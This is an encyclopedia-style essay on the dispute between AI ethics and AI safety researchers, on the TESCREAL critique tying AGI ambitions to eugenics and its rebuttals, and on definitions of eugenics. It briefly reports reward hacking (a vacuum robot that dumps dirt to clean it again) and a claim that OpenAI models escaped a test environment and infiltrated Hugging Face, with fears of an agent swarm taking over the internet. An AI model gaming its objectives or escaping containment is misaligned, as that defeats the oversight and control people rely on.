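# Present harms and future catastrophe in AI: the critique of AGI utopianism, its link to eugenics, and the replies

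## The two research communities and how they came to disagree

Researchers who want to limit the harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for about a decade over which harms deserve attention first. Some study the harms that AI systems and the companies that build them already cause, such as biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and pollution. Others study how people might lose control of much more capable systems, which could lead to human extinction. The disagreement began in academic articles and open letters, and by 2026 it had reached national legislatures and the heads of the largest AI companies. It also came to include an argument by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, that the wish to build human-level machines descends from eugenics, the movement that sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children.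 They trace this descent through a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

### The terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no generally agreed definition. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, described it as some AI researchers' long-term goal of developing systems that learn with humanlike breadth and outperform people at most mental work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not AGI however well it performs, because it does only one thing. Critics doubt that AGI is a scientific concept. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay from autumn 2026, argues that the term covers whichever human abilities are easy to grade and sell, and leaves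 out others, such as empathy.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. It does this because its makers gave it no reason to stop, not out of malice. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers any harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it.

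Present harms are the damage that AI systems and their makers already do. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated software that American judges used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. According to Crawford and Calo (2016), the investigation found that the software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as it did white defendants.

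The AI ethics research community grew up around fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems in use. In an early study from 2013, Latanya Sweeney compared Google searches for different first names. Names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for a criminal-records search than names that readers would take for white. Researchers in this community tend to trace such a result to the society that produced the data, so they look for remedies in law and institutions as well as in code.

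AI safety is the community that grew up around keeping advanced AI under control and aligned with what people intend. In an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its own dirt container, so it dumps the dirt, cleans it up and dumps it again. Safety researchers call this reward hacking, and it was one of five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit that paper with turning a philosophical worry into a technical programme. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good possible using evidence and calculation.

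The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are both contentious. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it harms. Using "ethics" only for work on present harms is also misleading, because the claim that we have a duty to protect future generations is an ethical one.

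### From *Superintelligence* to "Stochastic Parrots", 2014–2021

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out very well or very badly for them, and that its makers would have to work out how to control it before building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been writing about this idea for more than a decade, but Bostrom brought it to a much larger public.

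In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The signatories included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the three founders of DeepMind, and several leading figures in machine learning, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Days later Elon Musk gave $10 million for research along the lines of the letter, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

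The text that these people signed was mild. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does not mention extinction, and its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The longer document behind it, by Russell and colleagues, listed unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the chance that automation would widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender as "short-term" priorities, and the control of human-level systems as a "long-term" one. One coalition could still support both sets of priorities at this point. In July the institute published a second letter, in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons that act without meaningful human control.

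People also gave fear of powerful AI as a reason for building it. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby recalls in an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that two of DeepMind's founders met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Sam Altman first discussed OpenAI in 2015, as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough.

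The first prominent objection came in October 2016, when *Nature* published "There is a blind spot in AI research" by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who had helped organise four workshops on AI with the White House that year. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to measure those systems' lasting effects. One example was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma put them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who needed further care, and the program learned from those records. A researcher has to understand the hospital as well as the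 algorithm to catch this kind of error. Crawford and Calo therefore proposed "social-systems analysis", in which researchers from many disciplines study a system's effects on everyone it touches, at every stage from conception to regulation. They considered thought experiments about superintelligence valuable but insufficient.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which contains the most famous measurement in this line of work. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type, and ran them through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from the face. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women. A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden this gap.

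Gebru, who had co-founded the network Black in AI in 2017, joined Google and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. By then the complaint about distraction had spread well beyond fairness researchers. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars of AI and neighbouring fields in the summer of 2020. Interviewees repeatedly said that the dominant stories about AI, including those about superintelligence, misled the public about existing technology. The interviews are evidence of what these experts believed about public attention, not a measurement of it.

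Later in 2020 Gebru and Mitchell, with the linguist Emily M. Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" A language model is a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. The four argued that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, and that the environmental harm fell on people unlikely to benefit. They added that text scraped from the web over-represents dominant views, and that there is too much of it for anyone to document. They called such a model a "parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

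Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper. According to the foundation behind the Right Livelihood Award, as reported in BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026), Google asked her to retract the paper or take her name off it, and fired her when she refused to do either without certain guarantees. Google said at the time that she had set conditions for staying and that it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared in March 2021. That December Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which had researchers on several continents and was not controlled by a technology company. For many people in AI ethics, the episode settled how large companies would respond to internal criticism, and it influenced how they received those companies' later warnings about extinction.

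### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Musk were among the first 2,000 or so signatories, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in the letter's first footnote, next to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

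The paper's four authors objected to the letter in a reply published through DAIR (2023) on 31 March. They attributed the harms of AI to the acts of people and corporations, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In another passage, which Axbom (2023) reproduces, they criticised the institute's philosophy. They called it a "longtermist organization", meaning one that gives the far future a key place in its morality, and associated it with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Mitchell put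 the objection more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 of them, including Hinton, Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Unlike the pause letter, which had asked companies to stop some of their work, the statement committed its signatories to no action. That probably helps explain why chief executives could sign it.

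*Nature*'s editors answered in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Bristow and colleagues, the editors worried that talk of doomsday fed a race to build the most powerful systems and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of risk and regulation.

Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but the organisers had built the summit's programme around the most capable models, and critics took that as confirmation of their complaint.

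### What each side says of the other, and why two camps are too few

In 2024, Bristow and colleagues compiled the fullest catalogue of the two communities' complaints about each other. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes, and they withhold some references to protect individuals, which suggests how heated the exchanges were.

According to their summary, people on the Ethics side accuse Alignment of attaching probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. They describe its members as a homogeneous group, largely affluent white men from elite universities, who mistake their own outlook for humanity's. They also complain that Alignment has absorbed money and official attention and has belittled the expertise of those who study discrimination. People on the Alignment side say that Ethics rejects the possibility of uncontrollable AI without an argument, and that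 its members resort to insults, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect" and comparing the fear of them to religion. They also argue that working on algorithmic bias alone would be futile if uncontrollable AI does arrive.

Some of this quarrel is about manners, but Bristow and colleagues find a more basic disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Those who think it likely see everything else as less urgent, while those who think the chance negligible see resources going to a fantasy and begin to suspect the motives of whoever asks for them. The two communities also differ in values. Alignment researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give priority to those who are most burdened now.

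Yet the same authors argue that the two-camp picture is inaccurate. Both groups distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations. Each is divided internally, and many people belong to neither, including security professionals, open-source developers, and accelerationists, who want AI built faster. Someone may expect machines to take over most economically useful work soon and still think human extinction is far-fetched.

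Their case rests on published statements and contains no counts, but Roytburg and Miller provide some. They labelled 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by whether their vocabulary came from safety, ethics or both. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of links joined people in the same category, and only 9.5% of papers mixed the two vocabularies. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies somewhere in their work. This measure is generous, since one paper with a keyword from each list is enough to count, and the study leaves out journals, preprints and company reports. Another measure suggests a real but moderate separation. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher could be connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

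### Where the parties stand in late 2026

The warnings now come from industry leaders and concern the near future. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the field and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down enough to leave time for safeguards and outside checks, though not to stop training models. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), part of his reasoning was that OpenAI's models had broken out of their confined environment during a test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Musk endorsed the call. Hassabis agreed with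 the direction but thought the details were unfinished, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

In November Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would matter greatly for what followed. Common Dreams connected his post with an announcement from the week before. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, while working with the company's model Claude.

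Gebru draws a different conclusion from the same year. On 30 September she received a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel", for challenging concentrated power in AI. The foundation also credited her with exposing harms that AI already causes, particularly to communities facing discrimination, according to Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The next day, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that executives were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports that she regards OpenAI's mathematical results as a way to impress the public with a superintelligence that does not exist. Bender objects to journalists treating people inside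 the industry as the experts and labelling its critics sceptics.

Others don't fit neatly into either community. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that something like AGI may already exist, and that it is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are to land. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google, does not find extinction a credible risk either. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* she asks for a more precise conversation about safety, and worries that a slowdown would let a few large companies decide who gets access to the technology. Like many in AI safety, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian wants an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China to make the stop international. But he distrusts Wang's appeal for a reason Gebru could have given, writing that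 public debate should stop taking its cues from the AI industry.

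## What "TESCREAL" names, and whether it is one movement

Gebru's distrust of the AI companies rests partly on an account of why anyone wants to build AGI. She and Torres began working on this account in late 2022. Their drafts were full of words like "singularitarianism", so Torres made the acronym TESCREAL from the initials of seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The term became public in 2023. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen added "TESCREAList" to his Twitter profile and later removed it, before the journal *First Monday* published the paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", in April 2024.

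If the seven TESCREAL ideologies form a single movement, rather than being related but separate, a quotation from one prominent member is some evidence about the rest and not just about that member.

### The seven ideologies

Torres defined each ideology in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and Globaia has restated the paper's definitions for a general audience. The table largely follows these two accounts.

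| Ideology | What its adherents hold | Founders and date | A central text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for example in lifespan, intelligence and senses | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; the organised movement dates from the late 1980s | Bostrom, "Transhumanist Values" (2003) |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, and free individuals and markets should steer the growth | Max More and Tom Morrow, 1988 | More, "The Extropian Principles" (1998) |
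| Singularitarianism | Self-improving machines will cause a rupture in history, the Singularity, and people should help to bring it about | The word dates from 1991; Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil became its best-known advocates | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, spread through the universe and re-engineer it | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, 2010 | Goertzel, *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) |
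| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better by using probability theory and studying their own biases | Yudkowsky, with the website LessWrong, 2009 | Yudkowsky's essays known as the Sequences (2006–2009) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can with limited resources | The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord; the Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011 | MacAskill, *Doing Good Better* (2015) |
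| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and MacAskill, at Oxford; the name dates from the late 2010s | MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future* (2022) |

Max More used "extropy" as an imagined opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Few people call themselves Extropians today, but Torres includes the movement because its members and values passed into the later ones. The Singularity usually involves an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so becomes far more intelligent than its makers. Kurzweil expects the Singularity in 2045, and Yudkowsky once predicted it for 2025.

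Cosmism fits the acronym least well. Goertzel's modern version is distinct from Russian Cosmism, a nineteenth-century philosophy whose followers hoped to defeat death, resurrect their ancestors and travel through space, though Torres sees the older philosophy as a distant root of the bundle. Torres regards modern cosmism as nearly identical to longtermism, minus the explicit moral theory. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, treats it as a near-synonym for Extropianism. Since two well-informed writers equate it with different ideologies, it probably doesn't describe a separate community. The main reason to include it is Goertzel himself, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" after getting it from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind.

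The seven also differ in kind. Transhumanism and longtermism are views, while rationalism and effective altruism are communities with a method. Someone can use the method or go to the meetings without sharing other members' conclusions. Much of the dispute over the acronym comes from this difference.

### What Gebru and Torres set out to show

According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative journalism about projects and the money passing between organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics, transhumanism and other social phenomena.

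From this material they derived four properties that they believe unite the bundle. First, all seven ideologies have roots in transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and their present-day communities overlap. Second, the ideologies share a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, holding that an AGI with the right values would solve all our problems and one without them would destroy us by default. Third, discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ are found throughout the communities. Fourth, the bundle has wealth and influence. Jaiswal lists Musk, Altman, Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried among the current and former billionaires who have together put tens of billions of dollars into it.

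Published writings are good evidence of what Bostrom or Kurzweil believed, and news reports can document who paid whom. But neither can show how many ordinary members of a community hold a belief, or how much the belief contributed to anyone's decision to build AGI. To measure that contribution, Gebru and Torres would have to compare their subjects with people who pursued AGI without any connection to the seven ideologies.

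In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says that it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. One of those strands is the field's founding ambition. Three decades before the Extropians, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence.

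Gebru and Torres make some allowance for this. They accept that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to these ideologies, and that many people working on it do not realise how close they are to them. In 2023 Torres also granted that Microsoft and Google want profit, but insisted that this was only part of the explanation. Torres has since made a bolder claim. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres's later defence of the term, argues that an exhaustive explanation of the race has to mention all seven ideologies, and challenges Lazar to produce one that does not. Lazar could concede this and lose little, because a full history of DeepMind would have to mention Goertzel, but also a great many things that made no difference to the outcome. It is much easier to show that an ideology belongs in the history than to show that the race would have gone differently without it.

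### A family of ideas

The claim that the seven belong together can mean at least three things: that their ideas are related, that their supporters know and fund one another, or that they form a single doctrine. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and both critics and defenders tend to switch between them.

The TESCREAL ideologies hold together fairly well as a family of ideas. Torres has described the bundle as "a single entity extended across time", in which each ideology grew out of earlier ones and the borders between them blurred. This description best fits the first four, transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism. Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism. An Extropian coined the word "singularitarian", and Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the Extropian movement. Adherents of all four ideologies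 also hope that technology will turn people, or their successors, into something that is no longer human in the ordinary sense.

The remaining letters fit less neatly. In The Nerd Reich's interview *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, Torres says some of the ideologies are just versions of transhumanism and others are not. Rationalism has a clear line of descent through Yudkowsky, and the team that runs LessWrong says it is mainly motivated by wanting powerful AI to turn out well. But the site's readers may have other motives, such as learning about probability.

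The genealogy becomes uncertain with effective altruism. In the main text of the later defence, Torres derives it from Rationalism, but in a footnote says that both came directly out of transhumanism. The footnote cites Ord, who had defended transhumanism in an article with Bostrom and taken a job at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before effective altruism existed. Yet the movement began with global poverty, and its central demand, that people in rich countries give far more to those in poor ones, owes more to Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" than to anything an Extropian wrote. Effective altruism therefore has at least two sources, and its genealogy doesn't show which of them a given member's views resemble more.

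Brennan, the acronym's most thorough critic, accepts much of this. They agree that many conversations in Silicon Valley rest on unspoken assumptions: that human minds are not special, that the future is about to become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the concept of TESCREAL helps outsiders, who otherwise find these conversations baffling.

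Other writers have noticed a similar outlook. The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls it the "ideology of technological salvation", and Torres reports that Becker arrived at the idea before coming across the work on TESCREAL. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls it "The Mindset". Their agreement is decent evidence that the outlook exists, but weaker support for the acronym, because both describe the outlook without tracing it to seven ideologies.

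### A network of people and money

The social ties are the best documented part of the case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Yudkowsky later hired Goertzel at his Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel also started the Singularity Summit, a conference series that, according to Torres, helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another early investor in DeepMind, later co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

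The ties extend to the companies that now lead the field. Religion News Service reports that Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had connections to effective altruism, as did some of its first backers. One of them was Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

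These facts show who met, hired and paid whom, but not that these people agreed with each other. Founders take money from investors who do not share their aims, and people who spend years in the same small circles often become opponents. Brennan, who lives among Bay Area Rationalists and effective altruists, describes parties where half the guests believe the other half are driving humanity extinct.

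A funding total of tens of billions of dollars for the whole TESCREAL bundle is weak evidence of support for AGI unless the grants are separated by purpose. Brennan notes that large effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy take a "portfolio" approach, supporting some charities that mainly help people alive now and others that mainly help future people. Part of Moskovitz's giving therefore goes to causes unrelated to AGI.

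James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to tracing such connections at all. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a futurist think tank, and Sennesh was a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University when Bungacast interviewed them both for *Are we living in fast times* (2025). In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they accused Gebru and Torres of treating Silicon Valley's elite and a worldwide network of companies, universities and non-profits as promoters of a single toxic set of ideas, and of linking those ideas to eugenics and right-wing politics. They share some of the criticisms of the philosophies, and certainly of the billionaires. But they argue that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing that each philosophy has, and that condemning all of these philosophies discourages people on the left from thinking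 about humanity's future just when new technologies require it.

Torres finds the charge of conspiracy thinking laughable. Torres replies that the acronym stands for a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced a worldview, and that Hughes and Sennesh based their essay on a handful of social media posts, before the acronym's inventors had published anything on the subject. Torres has the stronger argument here. A conspiracy theory needs secret coordination. The case for TESCREAL relies on manifestos, books and donations that anyone can look up, and it could be true even if nobody planned anything.

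That reply does not address the complaint about progressive wings, which is harder to dismiss. Transhumanism's early advocates included socialists such as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal. Hughes himself argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a "libertarian version of transhumanism", which would leave Hughes out. Under that description, the T in the acronym stands for something narrower than transhumanism, and evidence about transhumanists in general counts for less.

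### A single doctrine

Torres often writes as if the bundle were one creed. The Truthdig article refers to "the TESCREAL worldview" and to a new secular religion. The summary of Torres's encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, goes further and describes a movement that began in the early 1990s and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015.

Brennan's main objection is that this confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. In Brennan's analogy, Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about very little, but a medieval peasant would notice that both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting and may criticise them afterwards. An observer could reasonably call this shared background liberal democracy, but would be wrong to conclude that anyone who accepts one policy of either party accepts all the others. Similarly, Brennan says, it is not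 unusual for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI while rejecting transhumanism and Extropianism.

Torres has answered this more than once. In a "TESCREAL FAQ", they denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. They exclude, for example, effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and not about AGI or longtermism. In the later defence, Torres repeats that the seven communities are distinct and attributes their mutual hostility to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar groups to magnify whatever divides them. Torres compares the seven to spots on a wall map of ideologies that look separate from close up but merge when seen from across the room. The views of Gebru and Torres are more than five feet away from them on the map.

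How close together the seven ideologies appear on the map depends on which opinions it measures. Their supporters have similar views on whether posthumans should colonise space, but differ widely on whether governments should stop the training of new AI models.

Torres has also been inconsistent about who counts as a TESCREAList. The Truthdig article first defines the word as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies. In the later defence, Torres requires a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species, either by transforming ourselves or by building machines that replace us. Torres adds that Gebru may see it differently.

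That last test is much the clearest, and it answers Brennan's example, because an effective altruist who rejects transhumanism fails it. But Torres also asserts that all TESCREALists share more or less the same vision of the future, and if a person must hold that vision to count as a TESCREAList, much of the assertion is true by definition. The open question is then how many Rationalists, effective altruists and AI researchers hold that vision.

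Both sides are mostly guessing about how common these views are. Torres thinks that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't use the word because the view seems too obvious to need a name. A reader who replied to the article guessed 5–10% of the area's adults, and less than 20% of people who work for technology companies. Brennan notes that many people in AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Torres and Brennan both argue from prominent individuals and people they know. A survey could narrow the disagreement by describing posthuman successors in plain words and asking members of each community whether they want them.

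Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, shows that the acronym does not settle who belongs to the bundle. The movement, which advocates rapid, unregulated AI development, gained a following around 2023, partly as a parody of effective altruism's caution. Its best-known proponent, Guillaume Verdon, holds that failing to accelerate is the real existential threat. An early e/acc website said that its authors had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". The acronym has no letter for e/acc, but Torres includes it in the bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres told Religion News Service that the two groups differ on timing, because many effective altruists doubt that society will be ready for superintelligence in the near future, while accelerationists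 think it is ready. In practice, Torres decides who belongs by their vision of the future, which excludes many people in the seven named movements. The acronym lists the movements that vision came from.

### Yudkowsky, Andreessen and a donor who buys malaria nets

Whether TESCREAL is one movement depends heavily on the test used, as three examples show. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, Andreessen wants it to go faster, and a hypothetical effective altruist gives only to charities that distribute malaria nets and has no interest in AGI.

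| Test of who is a TESCREAList | Yudkowsky | Andreessen | The malaria donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses most or all of the seven | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Has links to more than one of them | Yes | Arguable | Only if also, say, a Rationalist |
| Believes we ought to create posthumans | Yes | Unclear | No |

Yudkowsky and Andreessen each regard the other's camp as dangerous. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. The accused man had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky insisted that only law could prevent extinction and put some of the blame on accelerationists. Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson.

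Torres compares Yudkowsky with Verdon to show that such enemies hold nearly the same ideology. Both want superintelligent machines and a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy, and both have said they could accept the end of humanity under some conditions. Yudkowsky told an interviewer that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. In Torres's account, the one real difference is that Yudkowsky wants the machines to share human values and would delay building them until researchers know how to ensure this.

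Brennan disputes this portrait of Yudkowsky, calling him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Yudkowsky's quoted remark concerned an extreme hypothetical, whereas Verdon, as Torres describes him, does not mind whether superintelligence adopts our values. It is also strange to call it a small difference whether people now alive survive the arrival of superintelligence, since for most of them that would be the main point.

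Andreessen fits less well than Verdon. He has written that AI could "profoundly augment human intelligence" and make interstellar travel possible. These are transhumanist hopes, but neither is a call to create a new species. Brennan argues that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. That is hard to reconcile with Brennan's statement in the same essay that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume the future will soon become very strange. Brennan also admits that the two sides are alike, comparing them to different kinds of Lutherans, who hate each other most.

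How much the two men resemble each other depends on what we want to know. Calling them both TESCREALists doesn't help a legislator decide whether to halt the training of frontier models, since they give opposite advice, but it helps someone who wants to understand why so much public discussion of AI takes place between people who find galactic civilisation a natural topic.

The malaria donor is easier to place, at least since Torres published the FAQ. A donor who also belongs to a Rationalist group would still count as TESCREAL under the test of having links to more than one ideology, which looks like a flaw in the test. Torres could fairly answer that the movement's institutions have not treated all its causes alike. Carla Cremer, a former member, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tried out a system for scoring people in the community that added points for work on AI safety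 and deducted them for work on global poverty. Her report is evidence of what some leaders valued, and it suggests that the malaria donor belonged to the same network as the longtermists but had lower standing in it.

Many real effective altruists are harder to classify than this one. Brennan mentions people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Such a person may be a longtermist, or may want to stop people dying of infectious diseases. We couldn't tell from their job or donations whether they hope for posthumans.

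## Eugenics, and the historical line to transhumanism

Torres's clearest test for a TESCREAList is the belief that we ought to create posthumans, which Gebru and Torres trace back to eugenics. They say first-wave eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Second-wave eugenics dates from the 1990s, and its supporters hope to improve people through genetic engineering and other technology. Whether both count as eugenics depends on how the word is defined. People have understood it in so many ways since the late nineteenth century that Koch, in *Eugenics*, doubts anyone can define it with authority. Most historians start from Galton, who coined the word in 1883.

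### The parts of a definition

Galton coined the word "eugenics" as a short name for the science of improving stock. He meant it to cover every influence that gave "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Origins of Eugenics*, he believed that intelligence was hereditary and that the upper classes had most of it, so the higher birth rate of the poor alarmed him.

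Galton (1904) set out a programme in *Eugenics*, a lecture to the Sociological Society in London. Its aim, its means, the unit he hoped to improve, and its ranking of people help in comparing it with later practices.

Galton wanted eugenics to improve hereditary traits. He listed health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition as qualities that nearly everyone would want, and left out moral character because people would never agree about it. He favoured social pressure over force, and thought very few unsuitable marriages would take place if society frowned on them as some people frowned on marriages between cousins. He also proposed a "golden book" of thriving families, to honour parents whose children had outdone their classmates. His goal was to improve the nation or race. He wanted the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation, until the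 average Briton was as good as the better half of Britons in 1904.

The ranking relied on value judgements, though Galton presented it as neutral. He said eugenics would give each class or sect its best specimens and then leave them to work out their common civilisation in their own way. But he also sorted classes by their "civic usefulness" and expected eugenics to ensure that the "fittest races" represented humanity.

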